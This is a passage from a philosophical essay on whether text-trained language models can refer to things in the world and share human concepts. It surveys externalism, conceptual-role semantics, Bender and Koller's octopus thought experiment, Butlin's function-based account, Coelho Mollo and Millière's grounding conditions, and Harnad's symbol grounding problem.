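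The case isn't a proof, because one can reply that the man had his own concept all along, one that covers thighs, and that his belief was true in his own sense of the word. But if he had meant something of his own by "arthritis", the doctor's remark would have been irrelevant, and it is hard to see why he would accept it. Burge's argument is therefore most convincing when applied to people who are willing to be corrected, as most people are about most words. It also fits John, who would presumably accept a biologist's word that mushrooms grow from spores, and who was wrong about mushrooms rather than right about something else that grows from seeds.

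### Meaning without referents

Externalism about reference is widely accepted, and *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* calls externalism the received view in semantics. It is less clear how much of a word's meaning depends on reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) answer critics who claim that a model trained only on text can't have meanings because its words lack referents. They argue that most words don't get their meaning from reference, even for people.

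Some of their examples have no referent, or none that anyone can point to. We understand "justice" and "wit", and we can imagine an aphid-sized accordion. A perpetual motion machine couldn't exist. San Francisco has no king, but we can infer that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Other examples have an apparent referent that doesn't matter much. A treaty, for instance, stays in force even if someone destroys the paper it's written on.

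In Piantadosi and Hill's view, meaning comes mainly from the relations between concepts. Their most detailed example is a postage stamp. Most people imagine a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, but Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we would call each of them a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

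An externalist can accept many of the examples. An aphid-sized accordion doesn't exist, but aphids and accordions do, and we can combine concepts that we acquired through contact with each. Justice isn't an object, but a concept may refer to a property, such as one that fair verdicts share. Simple concepts that turn out to be about nothing are harder to explain. For example, chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things released. The encyclopedia article *Causal historical theory of reference* describes a version of the causal theory in which a name can be introduced even when there is nothing for it to refer to. This may explain how the word spread, but what the chemists understood by it must have come largely from its role in their theory.

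The stamp example also shows less than Piantadosi and Hill claim. They argue that reference can't determine the concept, because nobody could have considered every possible stamp. But nobody has considered every drop of water either, and on Putnam's account the word "water" still applies to all of it. Stamps do differ from water, because something is a stamp because of how people use it, so conceptual role is probably most of what determines the referent here. But that role picks out stamps only if the neighbouring concepts are about payments and letters. If their relations to other concepts have to establish that, Newman's objection applies to the whole network.

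Piantadosi and Hill disagree with the externalists about water. Piantadosi and Hill say that people enriched their concept of water, and even revised its reference, when they discovered that water is H₂O. Putnam says that the word applied to the same liquid in 1750 as in 1950. If its reference had changed, the discovery would have partly changed what people were talking about, and someone who had earlier called XYZ "water" might have been right. Putnam's description better fits how we normally think of discovery, as learning more about something people were already talking about.

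They don't dismiss reference altogether, however. They call it "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, relevant only to some concepts, and cite Putnam for those cases. They have a good argument against the view that a word without a referent has no meaning. But two concepts can both be meaningful and still be about different things, as Oscar's and Twin Oscar's are. Whether a language model can inherit referents from the people who wrote its training data is a further question.

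### Rabbits, parts and stages

The causal account has its own difficulty, which Quine's "gavagai" example in *Word and Object* (1960) illustrates. A linguist learning an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a momentary stage in the rabbit's life, so anyone in causal contact with one of these is in contact with the others. Pointing won't help the linguist tell which of them the word refers to, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at some of its parts and at its present stage.

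Even Putnam's lesson with the glass needs more than contact. The sample is a liquid, but also a drink and something transparent. The teacher says "this *liquid* is called water", and Putnam lets her leave out "liquid" only if the context makes it clear. So the learner must already be able to group things as liquids, which is part of the learner's conceptual network.

The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai that ran past earlier, since a rabbit may return but a momentary stage of one can't. He could also ask how many gavagais there are, since one rabbit has many parts. Both questions relate "gavagai" to words for sameness and number, so they use structure to select among the things that contact doesn't rule out.

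Quine objected that the linguist must translate those other words too. Suppose he takes the word for "is the same as" to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". The speaker's answers would then fit a translation that refers to rabbit parts or stages. Quine argued that, with enough such adjustments, several translations of the whole language would fit everything that speakers say and do, and there would be no fact about which was correct. This is the indeterminacy of translation, and it resembles Calvo Garzón's worry about networks.

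But contact and structure rule out different mistakes. If a machine's state normally responds to mice and never to horses, that counts against reading it as about horses, however well that reading fits the ranking. Contact can't rule out the rabbit parts, but the network makes them an awkward choice, because we would also have to reinterpret "same", "one" and "two". Quine would say that an awkward translation can still be correct. He may be right, but his argument applies equally to Joan and John, and even to what Joan said last year, so it gives no reason to doubt a machine's concepts more than a person's.

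### Using both

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, divides meaning into two aspects. Narrow meaning is in the head and accounts for how people reason and act. In the theory he defends, it comes from conceptual role. Wide meaning depends on which things in the world a thinker refers to. Block (1997), in the encyclopedia entry *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, calls theories of this kind "two-factor" theories.

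In Block's example, a teenager on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth both think "Michael Jackson struts", each about the singer on her own planet. They have the same fantasies and buy the same kinds of tickets, so their thoughts have the same narrow meaning. But if the Twin Earth singer can't strut and uses a stuntman, only the Earth teenager's thought is true, so their thoughts have different wide meanings.

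The reverse happens with "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates", which have the same wide meaning but different narrow meanings. Such a difference in narrow meaning can affect whether someone survives. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump aside. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" but believes he is Napoleon, he may stay where he is.

The two aspects are connected, because narrow meaning determines which referent a thinker has in each setting. In mathematical terms, it gives a function from contexts to referents. For "water", it would be a function *f* with

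*f*(Earth) = H₂O and *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The Oscars share the function, but it has different values on the two planets.

The existence of narrow content is controversial (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Narrow Mental Content*, 2002). One complaint is that nobody can say what the narrow content of a thought is. We can't use the word "water" to express what the Oscars have in common, because in English it already refers to H₂O. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) thinks that one could construct a vocabulary for this, but he doubts that narrow content would be more useful to psychology than ordinary content. If narrow meaning depends on a concept's whole role, a two-factor theory also doesn't escape the argument from holism, so Joan and John still need a looser standard, such as correspondence.

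As Goldstone and Rogosky report, the philosopher Gilbert Harman kept a single factor, a concept's role, but counted the concept's relations to external objects as part of it. The Oscars' concepts then differ in role because they are related to different liquids. This removes the need for two kinds of meaning, but anyone who wants to explain why the Oscars behave alike still has to separate the part of the role inside the head from the part outside.

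Stich himself proposed in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* that when we say what people believe, we compare their states with our own. The states can be similar in three ways:

- Causal-pattern similarity: they have similar causes and effects, including their effects on other mental states and on behaviour.
- Ideological similarity: they belong to similar bodies of belief.
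- Reference similarity: they are about the same things.

Stich uses the example of Mrs T, an elderly woman who is losing her memory, to show that a name can keep its causal link to a person after the speaker has lost most of her related beliefs. Asked what happened to President McKinley, she answers that he was assassinated, but she no longer knows what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. Her words may still refer to him, because the chain linking the name to him is intact. Yet most people hesitate to say she believes he was assassinated, because so few of the surrounding beliefs remain. According to Stich, context determines how much each kind of similarity counts, so there need be no single answer to whether two people believe the same thing.

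The table shows what each of these accounts implies about two thinkers who have the same referent but very different networks, and about two thinkers who have matching networks but different referents.

| Account | Same referent, different networks | Matching networks, different referents |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role alone | Not shared, if the roles differ enough | Shared |
| Causal contact alone | Shared | Not shared |
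| Block's two factors | Same wide meaning, different narrow meaning | Same narrow meaning, different wide meaning |
| Stich's three similarities | Similar in reference but not in surrounding beliefs; context decides | Similar in causal pattern and surrounding beliefs but not in reference; context decides |

Context can't decide everything, though. If a chemist on Earth says "Water is H₂O" and one on Twin Earth says "Water is not H₂O", both are right and they don't disagree. However well their networks match, people can contradict each other only if they are talking about the same thing. Understanding takes more than talking about the same thing, as Loar's two television viewers show. So a machine that says mushrooms grow from seeds contradicts Joan only if its word "mushroom" is about mushrooms. To understand the machine, she must also connect the word with the right concept of her own.

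## Can a system that knows only text refer to things in the world?

If a concept is about mushrooms partly because of contact with mushrooms, a text-only system is badly placed. All it ever receives is the word "mushroom" and the words around it. One can turn this worry into an argument, the argument from isolation:

1. A system shares our concept of a thing only if it has causal contact with that thing.
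2. Causal contact requires perceiving the thing or interacting with others.
3. A text-only system does neither.
4. So a text-only system doesn't share our concepts of things in the world.

Putnam and the philosopher Donald Davidson made similar arguments about machines that converse by typing. Twin Earth and Newman's objection support the first premise, at least for concepts that have a referent. The second premise is more doubtful. Most people who wrote about mushrooms had seen some, so perhaps a system can have contact with mushrooms through their writing.

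### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment meant to show that a system that knows only text can't refer to things in the world. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns. Eventually, it can predict B's replies to most of A's messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

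At first A doesn't notice, because much of the conversation is small talk. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" stand for, so it can't build the catapult or judge the design. It can only reply as B used to reply to similar messages, for example by praising the idea. Later, an angry bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real sticks and bears. They conclude that a system with access only to the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

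The prediction of failure has not held up. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and it therefore changes the story so that A never discovers the deception. Many readers will still feel that the octopus isn't talking about coconuts, but in this version they can't base that feeling on any mistake the octopus makes.

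It is also hard to say what the octopus lacks. The patterns in which the word "coconut" appeared in the messages depended on A and B having coconuts and on what they did with them. If the islands had grown only mangoes, the octopus would have learned different patterns. So a chain of causes runs from coconuts through the two speakers to the octopus. Most people are connected to enriched uranium only through what other people say or write, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

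Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device, the sensorigraph, that records everything people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime. A neural network then learns to predict the next moment of these recordings, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look of a coconut and the movements of opening one. But it would never have encountered a coconut itself, because all its data would come from people's encounters with them. The recordings carry far more information than text does, but that is a difference of degree. Anyone who thinks that this network is in contact with coconuts needs a reason to say that the octopus, which learns only from text, is not.

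### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a chain of this kind may be enough for reference. In one of their examples, ants happen to leave trails in sand that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The trails are not about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because nothing connects them to him. But if a friend sends the same sentence in a message, it is about Peano, even if the friend knows almost nothing about him. The friend's sentence is also false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

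A language model receives only strings of characters, but those strings come from people writing about things. Mandelkern and Linzen think this history may connect the model's words to those things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly attributes any grounding to human practice. When people refer to things, they leave traces in the relations among words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

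However, a machine can produce a name that inherits its reference without having a concept of the person named. A photocopy of a letter about Peano contains a name that refers to him, but nobody thinks the photocopier has a concept of Peano. To have the concept, a system must have and use an internal state that stands for him. Kripke's account also requires an intention to follow earlier speakers, and it isn't obvious that a language model intends anything. A weaker requirement would be a disposition to follow other people's use of the name and to accept correction, which a chatbot might have but a photocopier doesn't.

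The history of the text may well settle whether a system's words refer. Whether anything inside the system is about the same things is a separate question, and it matters more for sharing a concept.

### What the system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin answered the second question in terms of functions, in a 2023 article about sharing our concepts with machines. A descriptive representation, such as the sentence "My skin is red", has the function of carrying information about how things are. It can do this only if the skin is red, which is why the sentence is true in that case and false otherwise. The parts of a designed or evolved system get their functions from what the whole system is supposed to do. We can therefore work out what its states represent by asking what information the system needs to do its job.

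GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was built to continue a text in a likely way. To do this, it needed information about which words appeared in the input, in what order, and what tends to follow them. Butlin concludes that GPT-3 could represent the words "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes themselves.

An obvious objection is that GPT-3 knew things about the world. It answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, without being given examples or background text. But if it answered "Richard I" when asked which king of England came immediately before John, it might have represented the fact that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences such as "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. A system built to continue text should follow what people usually write,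 even when it is false.

Another objection is that people used GPT-3 to find out about the world, which seems to give it a function beyond language. Butlin replies that only a system's proper functions determine what its states represent. An artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided how its makers produced or modified it. Opening a tin of paint is what Butlin calls an expedient function of a screwdriver, because that use had no influence on the screwdriver's shape.

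One can dispute this last step. Researchers who look inside a language model often want to explain how its parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now, and for that purpose current uses seem more relevant than what the parts were first shaped to do. But if any use were enough to determine content, the same state in the same model could represent rashes when a doctor uses the model and only words when a crossword solver does. Butlin's restriction avoids this by tying content to something about how the system came to be the way it is.

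### A chatbot that asks about rashes

Butlin contrasts GPT-3 with a hypothetical chatbot that advises patients. The chatbot would also have only text as its input and output, but its job would be to find out what is wrong with the user and recommend what to do about it. It would probably do this by building up a record of the user's condition, for instance that he has a red patch on his calf and lives in the tropics. Because an accurate record tends to lead to good advice, the record would have the function of carrying information about a calf, even though the chatbot has never seen one.

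A system could represent a rash without having a concept of one, since perception and the minds of some animals perhaps represent things without concepts. Butlin's main test for concepts is whether the system can recombine what it represents. This is the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint: anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. A useful medical chatbot would have to represent a swollen ankle in one conversation and a swollen abdomen in the next, and draw the appropriate conclusions from each. It would also have to represent possibilities that nobody has mentioned to it. If a user reports a rash, for example, it might hypothesize that he has shingles and choose its questions to test that.

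For the chatbot to share Joan's concept of a rash, its concept must also have the same referent as hers. Butlin relies on social externalism, the view on which Burge's patient had a concept of arthritis despite his mistake about it. Philosophers have offered three explanations of how people acquire concepts from one another through words, and Butlin argues that each would apply to a chatbot.

One explanation is deference to experts, which lets Putnam use the word "elm" to refer to elms. A speaker defers if they are disposed to change how they use a word when others correct them. Suppose a medical chatbot applies the word "tattoo" to any ink mark on the skin. A user develops a rash where he drew on himself with a marker pen, and the chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo. If the chatbot defers, it should stop calling the drawing a tattoo when the user corrects it. Butlin expects medical chatbots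 to defer because using words in their own way would make their advice worse.

Schroeter and Schroeter offer another explanation, which doesn't involve experts. When we hear a familiar word, we normally take it for granted that the speaker is using it to talk about the same thing we do. This joins many people's concepts in one tradition, and the concepts in a tradition have the same content. A chatbot would treat a user's word "shingles" in the same way, unless the conversation suggested an unusual use.

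The third explanation, from Fodor and the philosopher Ruth Millikan, compares other people to instruments. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call may still reliably think of curlews when one calls, because a friend mentions the bird whenever she hears it. Similarly, a chatbot could track headaches by activating a certain state whenever users say they have one. People sometimes misreport their symptoms, but we also make mistakes about what we see.

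Understanding can fail even when two people think about the same thing, as it did for Loar's two television viewers. Butlin thinks shared words usually prevent this. The viewers had this problem because one of them said "he", which the other had to interpret. If someone says "Beech trees are native to the UK", by contrast, we can draw conclusions about beeches without a premise about what the speaker means by "beech". So a chatbot that inherits its concepts through words should have few misunderstandings of Loar's kind.

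Of the three explanations, deference and reliance on reports fit a chatbot best, because we can check for them by correcting the chatbot or comparing its states with the facts. Neither requires the chatbot to see anything. If Butlin is right, either the second or the third premise of the argument from isolation is false, depending on whether a typed conversation counts as interaction with others.

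### When developers train for accuracy

Butlin distinguishes language models, which continue text, from chatbots, which do a job in the world. This distinction is now hard to draw because today's chatbots are language models that developers have trained further on human feedback. By Butlin's definition, this training can give a model a new proper function. If developers reward accurate answers and adjust the weights accordingly, accuracy is an intended performance that guided how they modified the model. The distinction therefore still holds, but it now separates a model that has only learned to predict text from the same model after further training.

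How far this applies depends on what the feedback rewards. People who compare two answers about a rash may look up the facts, or they may prefer the more confident answer. If they check, training favours states that help the model to be right about rashes; otherwise it favours states that help the model to sound right, which may carry no information about rashes. A model can therefore have acquired the function of being accurate about some subjects and only the function of pleasing people about others. Butlin's imaginary chatbot had a single task with a clear standard of success, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of tasks, and its developers may have checked the results of only some of them.

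### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more general account of what a state needs in order to be about something. They call this referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks that the grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that this is the kind of grounding that matters for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions:

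- The state must carry information about the thing, through causal relations that may be long and indirect.
- The state must have a history of selection, by evolution, learning or training, for carrying that information.

Philosophers use the second condition to explain how a state can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. For a similar reason, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents. Correlation alone doesn't allow for this kind of mistake. The state doesn't have to be right most of the time, either. An animal may react to many harmless noises as if they were predators, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Its state still represents predators despite these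 errors.

For the first condition, take the simplest definition of carrying information. A state *S* carries information about a fact *F* if *F* is more probable when *S* occurs, so that

*P*(*F* | *S*) > *P*(*F*)

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states meet this condition because people's interactions with the world shaped the text the model was trained on. The structure of text can reflect the world, as its subject matter does. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the verbs appear in the order the events happened.

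The philosopher Iwan Williams sees a serious difficulty in the fact that people often write about things that are absent, past, future, imaginary or impossible. The word "coconut" in a text hardly makes it more likely that a coconut was near the writer, so a state that responds to the word carries little information about where coconuts are.

This is a good objection to treating the state as a coconut detector, but a model can carry information about other things. Text as a whole depends on general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, even if few sentences report a coconut in view. If coconuts grew underground, people would have written different things and a model trained on their writing would have different weights. Words are also more closely connected to things in some conversations than in others. When a patient types "I have a rash" to a medical chatbot, the probability that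 they have one goes up considerably.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly appeal to training on feedback. Developers use it to try to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and whether an answer is honest or helpful usually depends on facts outside the text. States that help a model give accurate answers survive the training because they carry the right information. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim this only for domains where the training emphasised accuracy. They add that a model that sometimes makes things up can still have states about the world, just as the nervous animal can.

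If what a state is about depends on how it was selected, then the states of an exact duplicate of a trained model that came into existence by accident would be about nothing, because nothing selected them. The duplicate would still give the same answers as the original. An ordinary copy doesn't raise this problem, because it has the same history as the original. People who find the result for the accidental duplicate absurd will want an account that depends on what a system can do now.

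Two readers of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post raised a different worry about the second condition. Wolfgang Stegemann observed that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and Wojciech Kryszak asked how a tuned model differs from a simple controller that engineers have adjusted to keep a machine steady. Engineers do seem to have selected the controller's states for the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they don't claim that states with content amount to understanding. But it means that meeting their conditions isn't enough for having a concept. Butlin's requirement that a system be able to recombine what it represents excludes the thermometer and probably the controller.

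### Could prediction alone be enough?

Before a language model is trained on feedback, its training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. This formula involves only text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that such training can still select for internal states that are about the world, because tracking the world is sometimes the most efficient way to predict text.

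Suppose there are 1,000 facts and people express each of them in 500 ways. A model could memorise all 500,000 sentences, or it could store the 1,000 facts and the 500 ways of expressing a fact separately. The second method requires only 1,500 items and also lets the model predict sentences it has never seen. Real language isn't as tidy, but it still allows far more descriptions than there are situations to describe. A model with limited room therefore benefits from representing the situations.

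The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Nanda and colleagues then found that certain directions in the space of its internal states encode whether a square is empty, holds a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holds one of the opponent's. They altered the network's state so that it encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the current player's, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed as they should if the piece had changed sides on the board. So the network has a record of the board and uses it to predict moves.

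Othello is an unusually favourable case, however. Its rules are exact, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, while ordinary conversation has few rigid rules. A list of Othello moves also completely determines the position on the board, so a network can work out the position from the moves alone, whereas a patient's description of a rash doesn't determine whether it is shingles. The experiment shows that prediction can produce states about something other than the next word, but that something can still be calculated from the text.

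### Structure that a system uses

The accounts discussed so far all rely on information. But if the relations among a language model's states mirror those among colours or cities, that resemblance may help to make the states about colours or cities. Williams (2025) examines this idea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He calls such a resemblance a structural correspondence. These are easy to find, as Newman's objection implies, so having one can't be enough. Williams thinks a system must also use the correspondence, in a way that explains its success at some task.

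The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where each place cell is most active when the rat is in a certain spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so relations among the cells match distances in the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs through these relations while the rat is still and finds a short path to its goal. If the relations didn't match the distances, the rat would choose bad routes.

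This answers Newman's objection, at least in part, because a task can determine which relation a ranking represents when the ranking alone can't. Suppose the machine with the ranked states *A*, *B* and *C* uses its ranking to choose travel crates for a mouse, a dog and a horse, and the animals fit their crates. We can explain this success if the ranking represents the animals' sizes, but not if it represents the alphabetical order of their names.

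Researchers have found many structural correspondences in language models. In an early network, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Abdou and colleagues found that colour words in three language models were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves in the LAB colour space. Gurnee and Tegmark could predict the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's internal states. A prompt about one event produced activity that fell between the activity for earlier events and the activity for later ones.

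Williams warns against concluding that the models represent colours, places or times, because a correspondence may be a coincidence or a by-product of a correspondence with something else. For example, people write about red and orange in similar ways because the colours look similar. A model that mirrors how people use colour words will therefore also mirror the colours, but the match with word use alone might explain its success.

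The isolation of a text-only system is again a problem here. Whether the rat succeeds in reaching a place depends on the layout of its surroundings, whereas the language model's task seems to be to produce text, and its success seems to depend on other text. Williams calls this the text-boundedness challenge. He doesn't think it is decisive, and considers it a real possibility that text-only models represent things in the world.

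Researchers could try to settle this by experiment. For example, a model might answer questions about which of two cities is nearer to a third. They could change the model's internal representation of one city's location, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board, and check whether its answers change as they would if the city had moved. If so, that would show the model uses its internal map. To find out whether its success depends on matching the world or matching what people write, they would need cities that people often misplace. If training rewarded correct answers, the map should follow the actual geography more closely than people's mistakes.

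### Only statistics?

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that language models don't pass even this kind of test. Under her functioning criterion, a system understands meaning only if the meanings of its states explain how it works and behaves. A system could meet this criterion and still not understand. Titus compares two explanations of how a model produces meaningful sentences. The first is that it follows what words mean. The second, the statistical hypothesis, is that it follows where words occur in text, and its sentences are meaningful because people place words according to their meaning. She finds the statistical hypothesis more plausible for all the models she considers, including ChatGPT.

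Titus's view is compatible with everything Mandelkern and Linzen say, since a system's words could refer because of their history even if their reference played no part in producing them. She does disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière, because she doubts that ChatGPT's further training changed the system's inner workings in the way her criterion requires.

Two kinds of evidence could count against the statistical hypothesis. One is how a model behaves when what people commonly write is false, as with popular misconceptions. But corrections of these misconceptions are also common in text, so a model that avoids the mistake may have learned to imitate the people who correct it. The other is the effect of altering a model's internal states. Titus considers a related method promising. It checks whether the causal steps inside a network match those of a meaning-based explanation. She examined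 an application of this method to BERT, an older language model, and did not think it provided strong evidence of sensitivity to meaning.

The Othello experiment meets her criterion better, at least for boards. The input was the same before and after the state was altered, so its statistics can't explain why the predictions changed. The explanation has to include what the altered state stood for. The state is also a summary of earlier moves, and training shaped the network to give such summaries the right weight, as a defender of the statistical hypothesis can point out. But the two explanations are compatible, because the state summarises the moves by encoding the position they lead to. Whether a general language model's states for rashes or coconuts work this way is an empirical question, and Titus's argument is a good reason not to assume the answer.

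### Refusing the question

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we should begin with simple observations of what language models do, not with such criteria. In *Going Whole Hog*, their 2025 defence of AI cognition, they observe that models answer questions, make suggestions and summarise documents, and they take these descriptions literally. They argue that answering a question normally goes with knowing things, that knowing goes with believing, and that nobody can believe that coconuts float without thinking about coconuts. They reject the reply that the model is just a next-word predictor, because a description of how a system works at a low level doesn't settle what it does at a higher one. They also argue that language models either have grounding or don't need it.

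Cappelen and Dever are right that nobody waits for a theory of reference before accepting that a stranger is talking about coconuts. But the stranger is human, and people who answer a question so regularly have thoughts about its subject that we seldom need to separate the two. The octopus story is meant to describe an answer without such thoughts. Calling the octopus's reply an answer about coconuts, in the full sense that implies belief, rejects the story's conclusion without saying what is wrong with it. Cappelen and Dever's approach does raise a problem for those who deny that the octopus refers to coconuts. If their condition on reference would also exclude some people, such as those who know a subject only from books, the condition is probably wrong.

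### Images, robots and tools

Many systems now take in more than text, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. GPT-4 could already accept images. Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper appeared in a journal in 2026, and their later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, listed two newer kinds of system. The first kind, vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, learns from images, language, the positions of a robot's joints, and records of its movements. The second kind combines a language model with memory, search, and tools that let it run programs or act on a computer.

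Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system's ability to refer to things in the world depends more on its history of selection than on its type of input, so these systems aren't necessarily better at it than a text-only chatbot. The table gives their verdicts.

| System | What its training selects for | Does this ground its states in things? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained only to predict text | Likely continuations | Perhaps in limited domains, such as board games |
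| Language model trained further on human preferences | Answers that people prefer, including for accuracy | Yes, where accuracy was part of the standard |
| CLIP, which matches captions to images | Correct pairing of images and captions | Poor candidate |
| SayCan, a robot that takes instructions from a language model | Nothing new in the language model, which doesn't learn from the robot's results | No more than before |
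| RT-2, a model trained to turn images and instructions into a robot's actions | Actions that achieve goals | Plausibly more than before |

In Takahashi and colleagues' experiments, CLIP networks matched the structure of people's concepts of objects better than any other networks did. Yet if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, these networks may still not represent the objects. Someone who thinks causal contact is enough for representation would disagree, because light from a dog helped produce the picture of the dog. But a network could learn to pair pictures with captions just by tracking patterns of pixels and words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think CLIP's training requires no more than that.

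Titus also applies her objection to systems that produce images from descriptions. She thinks learning which captions go with which images is just more statistics of the same kind. A robot that learns from whether it has picked up a cup is harder for her to dismiss, because its success depends on the cup itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a system made of several parts belongs to the language model, to the model and its tools together, or to a process that extends over many steps. If a chatbot looks up a rash in a medical database, for instance, the model may have learned only when to search and how to report the result. The whole system would then carry information about rashes that no single part carries.

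They also suggest that the content of a model's states might not match human concepts. If training selected a state because it helped with prediction or reward, that state may track a feature of the world that we have no word for. Suppose a model's "mushroom" state tracks whatever people write about with both appetite and caution, which includes most mushrooms, some shellfish and a few berries. The state would be about things in the world, but it wouldn't have the same referent as Joan's concept of a mushroom. Correcting the model's use of the word would help, as it did with the tattoo, provided the correction changed the state itself and not just the sentences the model produces.

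## What do concepts lack when they are learned without perception?

Correcting a model's use of the word "mushroom" might give its concept the right referent, but the model would still never have seen, smelled or eaten a mushroom. This may only make its conception poorer than Joan's, as John's was before he read about fungi. Or the word may mean nothing to the model, however well the model uses it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued for the second view for more than thirty years.

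### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every unknown word leads to more unknown words. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very difficult, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. Harnad thinks they succeed because they already have a first language and know about the world. He thinks learning Chinese as a first language this way would be impossible. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything except more symbols.

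The matching experiments with word vectors resemble the easier version. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could translate between languages without a bilingual dictionary because they had two networks of words to compare, and a reader of the result already understands one of the languages. The first-language learner has only one network and can match it only with the world itself, and Newman's objection applies to that match.

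In Harnad's solution, we store copies of what reaches our eyes and ears, which let us judge how alike two animals look. To identify an animal as a horse, we also have to learn which features reliably distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn such features. Once the name "horse" is connected to these features, we can use it to help explain other names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is like a horse with stripes, can then recognise the first zebra they see.

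In a more recent work, Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), discusses how many words need this direct connection to the senses. Suppose a dictionary defines "large" as "not small", "small" as "not large" and "huge" as "very large". Someone who knows none of these three words learns nothing from it. But anyone who has learned "small" from experience can work out "large" and then "huge", and starting with "large" would do just as well. (Harnad doesn't count words such as "not", which have no referents and whose use one can learn from grammar.)

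Harnad and his colleagues studied whole dictionaries by drawing an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines, so that circular definitions appear as loops. They looked for the smallest sets of words whose removal breaks every loop, called minimum feedback vertex sets. Anyone who knows the words in one of these sets can learn all the others from definitions. A dictionary has many such sets, each containing about 1,000 words, and all of them lie within a "kernel" of about a tenth of the dictionary's words.

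Harnad warns against concluding that a child could learn 1,000 words from experience and the rest from a dictionary, because lexicographers write for adults and children learn to deal with many kinds of things before they can name them. He imagines someone shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some poisonous. If she is alone, she has to find out by trial and error which features mark the edible ones. A companion who knew could tell her, but only if she already knew what the words for those features referred to.

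According to Harnad, a text-only model cannot connect any word to the thing it refers to. Its words have no direct grounding in the senses, so they cannot be grounded indirectly through definitions either, because indirect grounding has to start from directly grounded words. The shipwrecked woman could learn from the model which mushrooms to avoid, just as she could from a printed guide. Harnad calls the model's words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training data.

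An externalist could accept that description and point out that Putnam's word "elm" depends on botanists in a similar way. Harnad could answer that Putnam has at least seen trees and leaves, so he can understand what a botanist tells him about elms. The externalist and Harnad disagree about whether the system needs grounded words of its own or can rely on other people's. Harnad's argument shows that somebody must have grounded words. The elm case suggests that his argument is less convincing if it is about whether the system itself needs them to refer to things, but it is stronger if it is about what the system understands.

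### Ratings of flowers and pasta

If text leaves gaps in a model's concepts, one would expect them to be largest where the body matters most. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this using two sets of word norms, which are large collections of people's ratings of words. (They are a different team from the one that ran the reversed dictionary study.)

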